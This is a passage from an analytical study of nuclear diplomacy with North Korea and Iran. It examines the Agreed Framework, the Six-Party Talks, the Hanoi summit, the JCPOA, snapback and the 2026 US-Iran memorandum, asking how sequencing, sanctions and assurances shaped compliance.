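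That summer, the Bush administration had been about to offer North Korea a package of economic and diplomatic benefits, Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly told reporters (Los Angeles Times, 2002). Instead, it sent Kelly to Pyongyang in October to confront the government with the intelligence. Kelly said that Kang Sok Ju, who had signed the Agreed Framework for North Korea, admitted to the programme (Kerr, 2002, *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*).

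North Korean officials denied this. They told a contributor to Pacific Forum that Kang had said only that his country was entitled to nuclear weapons, and that when Kelly asked if this was an admission, Kang told him to judge for himself. Kelly and his team rejected this account. But *North Korea Has Uranium Enrichment Program*, a 2010 letter in The Korea Times, acknowledges that Kang never said outright that the programme existed, even though it expresses no doubt that it did. In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon. This showed that it had an enrichment programme by then, but not how far the work had got by 2002.

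The Agreed Framework does not mention enrichment, and its freeze applied only to the existing reactors and related plants. However, North Korea also promised in the text to carry out its denuclearisation declaration with South Korea, which ruled out enrichment plants. A secret enrichment programme therefore broke that promise but did not violate the freeze.

On 14 November 2002, KEDO's board suspended oil shipments starting in December and said that future shipments would depend on credible action by North Korea to dismantle its uranium programme completely (KEDO 2002). By the end of December, North Korea had expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it restarted its plants at Yongbyon.

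Each side had wanted the other to go first. Kelly said the North Koreans had suggested they might discuss enrichment after Washington promised not to strike first, signed a peace treaty and recognised their government. He called this order "upside-down".

Cutting off the oil looks like a poor decision if one compares the dangers from uranium and plutonium. American analysts thought the enrichment plant was at least three years from operating and might then produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. The stored fuel already contained plutonium for several weapons, and only the freeze kept North Korea from extracting it. But if the shipments had continued in full, KEDO would have kept supplying oil in return for the plutonium freeze while North Korea worked around it by pursuing enrichment. Withholding only part of the oil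 might have penalized enrichment and still left North Korea a reason to keep the freeze.

### "Action for action"

In 2003 China began hosting the Six-Party Talks, which also included the United States, both Koreas, Japan and Russia. On 19 September 2005 the six governments issued a joint statement. North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes, the United States said it had no intention of attacking North Korea, and the other five governments said they were willing to provide it with energy.

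In their joint statement of September 2005, the six parties agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action", but they did not list the steps. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2012) notes that the statement left the provision of a light-water reactor to be discussed "at the appropriate time". North Korea declared the next day that it expected the reactor before it disarmed, while Washington thought the appropriate time would come after disarmament.

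Four days before the statement, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern because of its North Korean business. The authorities in Macau froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks elsewhere grew wary of North Korean customers. American officials called this law enforcement and kept it separate from the talks. North Korea regarded it as a new sanction in the middle of a deal and refused to return to the talks until it got the money. On 9 October 2006, it tested a nuclear device for the first time.

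The bank freeze evidently hurt North Korea, which made release of the money a condition for talks even though the sum was small for a state. But the freeze didn't prevent the nuclear test, and by the time North Korea resumed serious bargaining, it had a proven bomb. Washington then agreed to resolve the freeze as part of a new deal, but the money reached North Korea only in June 2007 because banks were afraid to handle it. Pauly's point that senders can lose control of their own sanctions applies here, even though no legislature or ally blocked the release.

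The new deal, reached in February 2007, set a schedule for "action for action". In the first phase, North Korea would shut down its main plants at Yongbyon and receive 50,000 tons of fuel oil. In the second, it would declare all its nuclear programmes and disable the plants by removing or damaging parts so that restarting them would take time. The total reward, including the first shipment, would be worth a million tons of oil, and the other five governments would each provide a fifth.

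North Korea shut the plants in July 2007 and carried out much of the disablement. By March 2009, according to Manyin and Nikitin, China, Russia and the United States had each provided their full 200,000 tons in oil or equivalent goods. South Korea had provided about 145,000 tons. Japan had provided nothing, because it wanted North Korea to account for its abductions of Japanese citizens first. North Korea had therefore received roughly three-quarters of what the five countries had promised, and the United States had delivered its whole share, unlike in the 1990s.

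The schedule did not settle how anyone would check the declaration. The interpreter from Kelly's 2002 meeting, writing in The Korea Times (2007), had warned that the talks could not advance unless the uranium question was resolved satisfactorily. In 2008 the United States asked for a verification plan before it would remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea halted the disablement in protest. In October the United States removed it from the list, based on what American officials described as an understanding about inspections. In December North Korea refused to put the disputed parts of that understanding in writing.

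Manyin and Nikitin say that access to suspected sites outside Yongbyon played a significant role in the collapse. The steps North Korea completed were all at Yongbyon, where it had little left to hide. It refused only the access to suspected sites, which would have revealed whether it had plants elsewhere.

North Korea launched a long-range rocket in April 2009. After the UN Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea left the Six-Party Talks, and in May it tested a second nuclear device.

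### The Leap Day deal

The next bargain was much smaller. On 29 February 2012, North Korea announced that it would stop nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon while talks continued, and would let the IAEA monitor the enrichment halt. The United States said it would provide 240,000 tons of food, at 20,000 tons a month. US officials called North Korea's steps very modest and acknowledged that they were reversible.

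The two governments issued separate statements instead of signing one text, and the statements didn't match. On 16 March North Korea said it would launch a satellite. American officials said they had warned during the talks that a satellite launch would end the deal, because the rocket would use ballistic missile technology. The North Korean negotiator, Kim Kye-gwan, wrote that he had made it "very clear" that the moratorium did not cover satellites. The rocket exploded about 90 seconds after launch on 13 April, and Washington suspended the food aid before shipping any.

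If both men were telling the truth, they had each heard the other's position and announced a deal anyway. A sentence about satellite launches would have prevented either the dispute or the deal, and either outcome would have been better than an agreement that lasted six weeks.

### Singapore and Hanoi

North Korea had tested six nuclear devices by the time Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore in June 2018. Two months earlier, Kim had announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests. In Singapore he promised to work towards the complete denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula, and Trump offered unspecified security guarantees and suspended large military exercises with South Korea. Their statement contained no schedule, definition of denuclearisation or sanctions relief.

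They met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019 and discussed a specific exchange. According to Tuoi Tre News (2019), North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said his country would permanently dismantle all the plants at Yongbyon that produce plutonium and uranium, in the presence of American experts. The Arms Control Association's *Hanoi Summit Ends Abruptly* (2019) reports that Ri also offered a permanent halt to nuclear and missile tests. In return, North Korea wanted an end to the parts of five UN resolutions from 2016 and 2017 that hurt the civilian economy.

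Trump said that Kim "wanted the sanctions lifted in their entirety" (Fortune, 2019), but Ri said North Korea had asked about only five of eleven resolutions. The two accounts are closer than they sound. The early resolutions mainly restricted weapons and luxury goods, while the later ones banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year, and required other countries to send North Korean workers home. Frank Aum, a former Pentagon adviser on North Korea, told the Hanoi Times (*North Korea stages late night press meeting in Hanoi*) that Washington would see those five as the most important part of the sanctions.

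Trump also wanted more than Yongbyon. Ri said Trump had insisted on "one more measure", and an American official said Trump had urged Kim to "go all in". John Bolton, the national security adviser, then rejected any "action for action" arrangement. He said Trump had offered North Korea a great economic future if it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles.

There were good reasons to refuse North Korea's terms. North Korea would have kept its existing weapons and any enrichment plants outside Yongbyon, while the United States would have used up most of the relief it could offer for later steps. But Bolton's alternative required North Korea to commit to giving up everything before seeing whether relief would come. A smaller exchange, with the export bans eased in stages as Yongbyon was dismantled, would have avoided both problems. It would still have left North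 Korea with a nuclear arsenal for years, and possibly permanently, which is presumably why Bolton opposed it.

### Did North Korea cheat, or did Washington fail to deliver?

The table sets the agreements beside North Korea's plutonium production and nuclear tests.

| Period | Agreement in operation | Plutonium production at Yongbyon | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1994 to December 2002 | Agreed Framework | Frozen | 0 |
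| January 2003 to July 2007 | None | Resumed | 1 |
| July 2007 to April 2009 | Six-Party schedule | Shut down | 0 |
| April 2009 to September 2017 | None, apart from six weeks in 2012 | Resumed | 5 |
| April 2018 to February 2019 | Announced halt to tests | Not covered | 0 |

North Korea stopped making plutonium for almost ten years in total, and never tested a nuclear device while an agreement was operating. The absence of tests is weaker evidence that the agreements prevented testing than it seems, because North Korea may not have had a device ready to test in the 1990s, and a government that has decided to test will naturally abandon its agreements first.

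The value of the long freeze depends on what would have happened without it. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* cites Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador, who thought North Korea could have had as many as 100 weapons by 2003. To make that many, North Korea would have had to finish its two large reactors, which is doubtful because famine killed between 5 and 10 percent of its population in those years. Even so, it never completed either reactor, and the fuel from the small one stayed in storage for eight years.

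The secret enrichment programme is the best evidence that North Korea took the inducements and cheated, and the 2012 rocket launch also supports this view. But the freeze is hard to explain this way. A government that only wanted to deceive would hardly have left enough plutonium for several weapons under inspection for eight years while the promised oil came late and work on the promised reactors barely started. Simple cheating also doesn't explain why North Korea disabled equipment at Yongbyon in 2007 and 2008.

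The opposite account blames Washington for under-delivering and for abandoning limits that worked. The late reactors, the Banco Delta Asia freeze and the oil cutoff all support it. *Did North Korea Cheat?*, an article questioning the American charge, stresses that in 2002 the oil stopped before North Korea expelled the inspectors and resumed reprocessing. But American failures do not explain the uranium work well. If the programme was already growing by the summer of 2002, North Korea must have begun it while the oil was still arriving. In 2009 North Korea left the talks after the United States had delivered all its promised fuel, and in 2012 Washington had hardly had time to break its promises.

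A third explanation fits more of the record. North Korea may have doubted that the benefits would come or last (a low q in the inequality for when a target complies), and so traded away the part of its programme that others could see while keeping a second programme as insurance. To the Americans, this insurance looked exactly like cheating, and their response confirmed North Korea's doubts.

We can't tell from the record whether North Korea kept its enrichment program as a hedge or simply meant to cheat. A government that was hedging would have given the program up once the reactors were running and relations were normal, while one that was cheating would have kept it, but neither condition was ever met. Fuel oil and small concessions were enough to get a freeze. There is no comparable evidence that any offer would have persuaded North Korea to give up the weapons themselves, and it would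 probably demand more now than it did before 2006, because it has an arsenal to lose. Its officials also cite Libya as a warning to states that disarm.

### The position in late 2026

In September 2025 Kim made a conditional offer of his own. He was willing to talk if the United States dropped its demand for denuclearisation, according to Kurdistan24's *Kim Jong-un Cites ‘Good Memory’ of Trump in Conditional Offer of Talks*. He also said that North Korea would "never, never" denuclearise and would not trade its weapons for sanctions relief.

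Sanctions relief is worth less to Kim than it was in Hanoi because Russia and China no longer support much of the pressure. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had investigated breaches of the sanctions, while China abstained. The resolutions remained in force, but a monitoring team set up by the United States and ten other governments took over the panel's work outside the UN. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump says Kim Jong-un ‘responded’ to dialogue offer* describes how North Korea has obtained military technology, money and food from Moscow in spite of the sanctions since sending troops to fight for Russia against Ukraine. Closer ties with China have also helped North Korea. Because these two neighbours barely enforce the sanctions, offering to lift them or threatening to tighten them is unlikely to have much influence on Kim.

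In August 2026 Trump scaled back a military exercise with South Korea as a unilateral gesture, and the State Department said it was open to talks "without preconditions". Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, said the exercise was still aggressive, and North Korea launched about ten ballistic missiles that week, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump courts Kim Jong Un*. Osgood would have advised Washington to keep making such gestures for some time before judging the response. But North Korea had asked for a change of policy, and the State Department repeated its commitment to complete denuclearisation that same week.

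Trump then travelled to Asia in November without meeting Kim. The Wall Street Journal reported afterwards that American officials had considered declaring the Korean War over, opening liaison offices, and asking North Korea in a statement to limit its tests, without demanding that it dismantle anything. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump sought Kim summit before Asia trip*, which relays the report, adds that North Korea set conditions Washington could not accept, but doesn't say what they were. An administration official denied any push for a summit, and the White House said its position on denuclearisation had not changed.

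If the report is accurate, the officials were considering less than their predecessors had sought in 1994, when the freeze was supposed to lead to dismantling. The IAEA has reported that North Korea is expanding an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump* (2026). A limit on tests alone would not stop that expansion.

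## The Iranian negotiations, 2003 to 2026

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so other governments have bargained with it mostly over enrichment, the process that concentrates the uranium isotope needed for a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and bombs use about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can make both. Iran says it is entitled to enrich for civilian purposes. The United States has usually wanted Iran to stop enriching altogether. It accepted limited enrichment mainly in the talks that produced the 2015 agreement and in the later attempt to revive that agreement.

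### The European talks of 2003 to 2005

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. By October 2003 American troops were in neighbouring Iraq, and Iran faced a possible referral to the UN Security Council. It agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. The Europeans said Iran could expect easier access to modern technology once it had resolved the inspectors' doubts.

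The two sides soon disagreed about what the suspension covered, because Iran kept making centrifuge parts. The Paris Agreement of November 2004 settled this by listing the suspended activities, and it kept the suspension in force while the two sides negotiated a long-term arrangement. In March 2005 the United States added two small rewards, dropping its objection to Iran's application to join the World Trade Organization and saying it would consider licensing spare parts for Iranian airliners.

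The talks broke down over what would follow the suspension. In early 2005 Iran proposed a phased plan that would begin with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection and lead to an industrial plant. In August the Europeans offered trade, a secure supply of fuel and help with power reactors, but only if Iran gave up making its own fuel. Iran rejected the offer and within days restarted conversion, which turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges use.

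The suspension held back enrichment for most of two years, but it did less to slow other work. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator at the time, later said that Iran had kept installing equipment at its Isfahan conversion plant while it talked to the Europeans.

### The 2006 package and the sanctions that followed

In June 2006 the United States, Russia and China joined the three European governments in making a larger offer, which included light-water reactors, guaranteed fuel and more trade. Iran had to suspend enrichment before negotiations could start. The Security Council demanded the same suspension in July. In December it imposed its first sanctions, which restricted trade in nuclear and missile goods and froze the assets of people and companies involved in the programme. The Council promised to suspend the sanctions if Iran suspended enrichment, which would also have allowed negotiations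 to start.

Iran did not accept the offer. In the spring of 2006 it had 164 centrifuges enriching uranium, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000.

In October 2009 the six governments tried a smaller exchange. Iran would send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium abroad and receive fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. Iran's negotiators accepted this in principle, but its leaders did not. In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to agree to almost the same terms. By then Iran had begun enriching to 20 percent, and 1,200 kg was about half of its stockpile, down from about three-quarters in October. The United States rejected the deal, and in June the Security Council added more sanctions. Spaniel's model predicts this kind of failure when the programme changes and the terms stay the same.

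Between 2010 and 2012 the United States and the European Union tried to cut Iran's income. Congress threatened foreign banks that dealt with the Iranian central bank, the EU stopped buying Iranian oil, and SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions, cut off many Iranian banks. Oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in 2013, and the currency lost more than half its value in 2012. But Iran also more than doubled its number of installed centrifuges between 2011 and 2013.

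### The interim deal of 2013

American officials had been meeting Iranians secretly in Oman since 2012, and in March 2013 they indicated that a final agreement could allow some enrichment. In June Iranians elected Rouhani president after he campaigned on ending the country's isolation. On 24 November Iran and the six governments announced a six-month interim deal, which took effect in January 2014.

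Iran agreed not to enrich above 5 percent, not to install more centrifuges, and not to advance a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. It also agreed to dilute half of its uranium enriched to 20 percent and turn the rest into oxide, which is harder to enrich further. This stockpile mattered because enriching natural uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Inspectors could make daily visits to Natanz and to Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain.

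The White House estimated that the relief was worth about $7 billion. This included $4.2 billion of Iran's own oil revenue, which foreign banks would release in eight instalments. Two of these depended on the IAEA confirming progress on dilution. Iran could also trade in petrochemicals, gold and car parts. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place, and the White House expected the oil sanctions alone to cost Iran about $30 billion over the same six months.

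Iran was therefore better off than before but still had a strong reason to want a final agreement. The parties extended the deal twice, and the IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to it. Unlike the North Korean freeze of 1994, the deal led to the dismantling it was meant to prepare for.

### The 2015 agreement

The seven governments and the EU concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July 2015. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. For the first ten years, it could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

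Iran had to take most of its steps before it got the main relief:

| Date | Iran | The other parties |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Starts dismantling | Issue waivers and legal acts that have no effect yet |
| January 2016 | Has removed the surplus centrifuges, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and filled the Arak reactor's core with concrete | Relief takes effect once the IAEA confirms these steps |
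| October 2023 | Seeks ratification of wider inspections by its parliament | The EU ends more sanctions, and the US government asks Congress to repeal its own |
| October 2025 | Remains under some limits until 2031 and later | The Security Council closes the case |

Because the waivers were ready beforehand, Iran did not have to dismantle its equipment and then wait for Washington to decide what to do. But a waiver only suspends a law, and the president had to renew these every few months. The United States was not due to seek permanent repeal until the eighth year, so American sanctions relief was easy to reverse for most of the agreement's life.

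The snapback procedure reversed the usual effect of a veto. Any party could notify the Security Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or the old sanctions would return automatically. A permanent member that wanted them back could veto the resolution, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. The procedure was due to expire in October 2025.

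Iran stated in the text that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Using snapback to punish a violation would therefore put the whole agreement at risk.

### Compliance and the American withdrawal

From January 2016 until mid-2019, the IAEA's regular reports showed Iran within the limits on enrichment and stockpiles. Twice in 2016, Iran exceeded the agreed 130 tonnes of heavy water, by less than a tonne each time.

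Sanctions relief was less complete. Oil exports recovered quickly, but large European banks avoided business with Iran because the United States kept other sanctions in place. In 2014 it had fined the French bank BNP Paribas almost $9 billion over business with Iran, Sudan and Cuba, and no waiver guaranteed that other banks would escape similar fines.

On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and began restoring all the sanctions. He objected that its limits would expire and that it covered neither Iran's missiles nor its support for armed groups abroad. He could restore the sanctions without snapback by no longer waiving the American laws that imposed them. Foreign companies then had to choose between the Iranian market and the American one. The Europeans set up a barter channel to keep some trade going, but it completed only one transaction.

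Iran stayed within the nuclear limits for another year. From July 2019 it broke them in stages, announcing each breach in advance and saying it would reverse the breaches if relief returned. It first exceeded the 300 kg limit and enriched to 4.5 percent. In January 2021 it resumed enriching to 20 percent, and in April, after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching to 60 percent. It also reduced inspectors' access. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 9,900 kg of enriched uranium, almost 50 times the limit, including 440.9 kg at 60 percent. By the agency's measure, about 42 kg at that level is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had material for about ten.

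In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, arguing that the Security Council's resolution still named it as a party to the agreement. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected this argument, and the attempt failed.

President Biden's administration tried to restore the agreement in talks that began in Vienna in April 2021. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, and American officials replied that they could not bind their successors. Negotiators had an almost complete text by March 2022. The remaining disputes included the American listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation and an IAEA investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. By that autumn the talks had stalled.

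### Did sanctions produce the 2015 agreement?

Supporters of pressure say the oil and banking sanctions forced Iran to deal. Others say the agreement became possible when Washington stopped insisting on zero enrichment. The sanctions and the zero-enrichment demand were each present in some periods and absent in others, which allows a rough comparison.

| Period | Severe oil and banking sanctions | Washington accepted some enrichment | Result |
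|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | No | No | Temporary suspension |
| 2012 | Yes | No | Programme expanded |
| 2013–2015 | Yes | Yes | Interim deal and JCPOA |
| 2018–2020 | Yes | No | Iran complied for a year, then broke the limits |
| 2021–2022 | Yes | Yes | Talks failed |

The second and fourth rows are evidence against the idea that sanctions were enough, because Iran added centrifuges while its oil income collapsed, and did so again after 2019. The timing is also weak evidence against it. The talks in Oman began before Iranians elected Rouhani, so his victory cannot explain Iran's first contacts.

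No row shows what would have happened if Washington had accepted enrichment without severe sanctions. The nearest evidence is from 2005, when Iran faced no oil embargo but proposed to accept inspections and a limited start at Natanz. It wanted an industrial plant later, however, whereas in 2015 it accepted a ten-year limit on its centrifuges and shipped out nearly all its uranium. This comparison suggests that accepting enrichment made an agreement possible and that the sanctions made its terms stricter. Sanctions relief was also most of what Iran received, so without sanctions the six governments would have had to offer something else.

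This complicates Rupal Mehta's claim, which Cone cites, that positive inducements brought Iran to the deal. Washington made a real concession by accepting Iranian enrichment, but most of the money was sanctions relief or Iran's own frozen income.

The comparison also supports Bas and Coe's expectation that later deals are more generous. The Europeans' 2005 offer allowed Iran no centrifuges, when it had hardly any running, while the 2015 deal let it keep more than 5,000. Another government could conclude that building centrifuges first had won Iran better terms, though Iran had lost far more in oil revenue than most governments would risk for that.

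The last row is the hardest for both accounts to explain. In 2021 and 2022 Iran faced severe sanctions and the United States accepted Iranian enrichment, yet the talks failed. Iran had a more hardline president by then, Chinese refiners were buying much of its oil, and its engineers had gained knowledge that no agreement could remove. Iran had also seen the United States leave an agreement that Iran was complying with. The record doesn't show which of these mattered most.

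### The strikes and snapback of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By one account, he offered to lift sanctions and normalise relations if, within two months, Iran dismantled its nuclear programme and stopped supporting armed groups, and he threatened military strikes if it refused. Khamenei reportedly agreed to talks only after advisers warned him that war and economic crisis could bring down the government. Pressure therefore seems to have helped start the negotiations.

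An Iranian news outlet reported that Iran proposed another staged exchange at the first round in Oman in April. Iran would first lower enrichment to 3.67 percent temporarily in return for access to frozen money and permission to export oil. It would then permanently end high-level enrichment and restore inspections if the United States lifted further sanctions and persuaded the Europeans not to use snapback. American officials gave mixed signals about enrichment, then settled on demanding that Iran stop it entirely.

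On 13 June, a day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations and two days before the next scheduled round of talks, Israel attacked Iran. American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The strikes severely damaged the plants, but inspectors lost track of the uranium enriched to 60 percent.

Britain, France and Germany could still trigger snapback until 18 October. They offered to postpone this deadline if Iran resumed talks with Washington, readmitted inspectors and accounted for the uranium. Iran did not satisfy them, and they started the 30-day procedure on 28 August. On 9 September Iran agreed with the IAEA on a way to resume inspections, but warned that it would not honour the agreement if sanctions returned. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned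 on 28 September.

The snapback procedure worked in law as its designers intended, since Russia and China could not stop it. But both countries declared it invalid and said they would not apply the sanctions, much as they have stopped enforcing those on North Korea. The extra loss to Iran was also smaller than it would have been in 2017, because American sanctions had already driven out most Western companies. The threat of snapback got Iran to sign the inspection arrangement, and carrying out the threat removed Iran's reason to honour the arrangement. This was hard to avoid, because the Europeans' power to use snapback would have expired three weeks later.

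### War and the June memorandum

American and Iranian negotiators met again in February 2026, during a large American military build-up and after Iran had violently suppressed mass protests. On 28 February, with the talks unfinished, the United States and Israel launched a much larger attack, which killed Khamenei. Iran struck back at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, was badly disrupted. A ceasefire began in April. When talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, the United States blockaded Iran's ports.

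By June 2026 the two sides were close to an interim agreement. IANS's *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies* (2026) quotes a senior American official who told reporters on 12 June that Iran would get nothing for signing or negotiating. Iran would receive economic rewards only as it carried out verified steps, such as handing over enriched uranium and dismantling plants.

The text that American officials released five days later was more generous at the start. Treene, Liptak and Salem, in *US releases official agreement with Iran*, reproduce all 14 points, and the main exchanges were:

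| When | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| On signing | Starts lifting the blockade, waives sanctions on oil exports and adds no new sanctions | Arranges safe passage through the strait, free of charge for 60 days, and keeps its nuclear programme as it is |
| Within 30 days | Ends the blockade | Clears mines and other obstacles to shipping |
| In a final deal, due in 60 days | Ends all sanctions on an agreed schedule | Disposes of its enriched uranium, at least by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision |

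The United States also promised to make Iran's frozen funds fully available once implementation began, but left the procedure to later talks. The final deal would settle how much Iran could enrich. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) stressed that the memorandum would waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

Trump signed the agreement at Versailles on 17 June. The early oil relief did not depend on any nuclear dismantling, and talks on a final deal would start only after both sides had begun to carry out the ceasefire, shipping, oil and funds provisions. An official told Treene and colleagues that the agreement gave Washington "a dial" for increasing relief as Iran behaved better. That description fits the final deal better than the opening exchange. The agreement provided for a body to monitor compliance but did not name its members or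 specify the test it would apply.

The two governments' descriptions of the deal also differed from each other or from the text. CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026) notes that officials dictated the text to journalists and that Iran had not officially released a version. American officials said Iran had made further nuclear commitments in private. Under the memorandum, the United States and its regional partners would develop a plan worth at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction. Financial Express' *Inside the US-Iran MoU* (2026) sets this beside Trump's statement that "we are not investing any money in Iran". Vice President JD Vance said the Gulf states would pay if Iran complied. Those positions are compatible, but an Iranian official would have struggled to estimate the reward.

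### Three weeks to breakdown

The US Treasury issued a licence for Iranian oil sales on 21 June. JNS's *US reimposes oil sanctions on Iran* reports that it was valid for 60 days and waived nearly a dozen sets of sanctions. The Treasury revoked it 16 days later, on 7 July, after Iranian missiles hit commercial ships near the strait. Iran had until 17 July to complete sales already under way.

*US revokes license authorizing sale of Iranian oil* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that an American official defended the decision by saying that the memorandum was "entirely performance-based". The United States also bombed Iran, and another official said the aim was punishment, according to Iran International's *US strikes on Iran are 'punishment, not proportional,' US official tells CNN* (2026). By 8 July the ceasefire was over.

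The missile attacks were hard to reconcile with a promise to use best efforts to keep commercial ships safe. But the two sides had never agreed on who controlled the strait. The memorandum left the strait's future administration to talks between Iran and Oman, and Iran's chief negotiator said Iran would charge ships for passage once the 60 days were over. Kurdistan 24's *US Treasury Revokes License Allowing Iranian Oil Sales* (2026) adds that a one-week arrangement to stop attacks had just expired without a replacement, and that Iran tied its conduct in the strait to the release of $24 billion in frozen assets. The memorandum had promised the money but did not specify how or when Iran would get it. Like the Leap Day deal with North Korea, the memorandum addressed the most dangerous dispute in terms that each government could interpret differently.

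The response also undid most of the bargain. If the United States had instead suspended the licence for a month, Iran could have regained it by leaving ships alone. Once Iran had lost its legal oil sales and come under attack, it had little to gain from keeping the strait open. The ten days allowed for finishing oil sales could have given mediators some time, but the bombing had already started.

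### Who goes first, September to December 2026

The US Treasury then tightened the sanctions further in August and September by suspending licences for some academic exchanges, personal money transfers and aircraft safety work, according to *Sanktionen gegen Iran* (2026), a summary of the orders by the Lebanese outlet Libnanews. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that by late August Trump had lost interest in reviving the June terms and preferred economic pressure.

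In late September Qatar and Pakistan tried to mediate during the UN General Assembly. *Trump offers Iran economic relief for concrete nuclear concessions* (Ravid, 2026) reports American officials as saying that Trump would give sanctions relief and release frozen funds in return for concrete nuclear steps. Iran wanted to begin with the strait and the blockade. One official said Iran had shown flexibility on the nuclear questions, but the two sides disagreed about the timing of commitments and who would take which steps first. He wanted Iran to assure the United States that it was serious, because Iran had fired on ships under the previous deal.

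The same day, Trump denied making the offer. "I offered them NOTHING," he wrote in a post quoted in Reuters' *Trump denies offering Iran sanctions relief* (2026). The officials may have described a position he had approved but did not want to admit to, or one he had never approved. Iran could not easily tell which, and it had little reason to give up uranium for an offer the president publicly said he had not made.

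Iran proposed its own sequence for restarting talks, a seven-day timetable that required Washington first to halt hostilities, lift the blockade and waive sanctions. By November it had shortened the timetable to two days. Reuters' *Iran defends two-day proposal for peace talks after US rejects conditions* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called some of the conditions "outrageous and ridiculous", while Iran's foreign ministry called the plan the most reasonable offer available.

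Iran also sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after Washington had met seven demands. Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* lists sanctions relief, frozen assets and war reparations among the demands, and says Washington insisted that any first round of talks cover nuclear issues. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*, citing Al Arabiya and Al Jazeera, says the United States wanted a road map and written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said Iran could negotiate over its uranium enriched to 60 percent but would not send it abroad.

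On 29 November Araghchi said the talks had made no new progress. In a Hindi report by the Indian news agency ANI (2026), he argued that Iran's demands were not new and that many already carried Trump's signature. He had a point about several of them, since the June memorandum included an end to the war, the removal of the blockade, oil waivers and the release of funds. But it did not include reparations, and under its terms Iran was to open the strait at the same time, whereas Iran now wanted its conditions met first. On 1 December a Qatari official said contacts were continuing, but the strait remained contested and the blockade was still in place.

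### What withdrawal and war did to later promises

The IAEA's reports show that Iran was observing the main nuclear limits when the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran had received less than three years of sanctions relief under an agreement meant to lead to permanent relief. It is a fairly safe inference that this made Iran less confident that a later American promise would last. In 2021, Iran asked for guarantees against another withdrawal, and in November 2026 Araghchi asked what the point was of an agreement that might collapse in two months. He said that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June deal, though it was about three weeks after Trump signed it.

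The attacks of June 2025 and February 2026 also gave Iran reason to doubt that negotiating would keep it safe, because both came during talks. Reuters lists among Trump's war aims creating conditions in which Iranians could topple their leaders, and no nuclear concession would satisfy that aim. The June memorandum was meant to address this problem with a promise not to use force or interfere in Iran's internal affairs. Three weeks later, after Iran had fired on ships, American aircraft were bombing Iran again. Given Pauly's assurance dilemma, we would expect Iran to give the next such promise little weight.

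Yet the war also made refusal more damaging for Iran, and Iran did sign an agreement after it. The Iranian government evidently still placed some value on American promises. The agreement gave Iran oil sales and an end to the blockade early on and left the disposal of its uranium for later, an order that a government would prefer if it distrusted the other side.

A government that thinks it has the upper hand would also demand early relief and reparations. Iran could threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and this leverage may explain its demands just as well as distrust does. One way to tell would be to offer Iran less money in a form that Washington could not take back. A government worried mainly about broken promises might accept, while one using its leverage would probably hold out for more.

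Getting relief first would also give Iran little protection. Washington can cancel an oil waiver in a day, as it did in July, and Iran can close the strait almost as quickly. Money that Iran has already spent is much harder to recover, and so is uranium that has left the country. Each side most wants these hard-to-reverse steps from the other, but the June memorandum left the payment procedure to later talks, and Iran has ruled out sending its uranium abroad.

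## Libya, Iraq and Ukraine as tests of assurances

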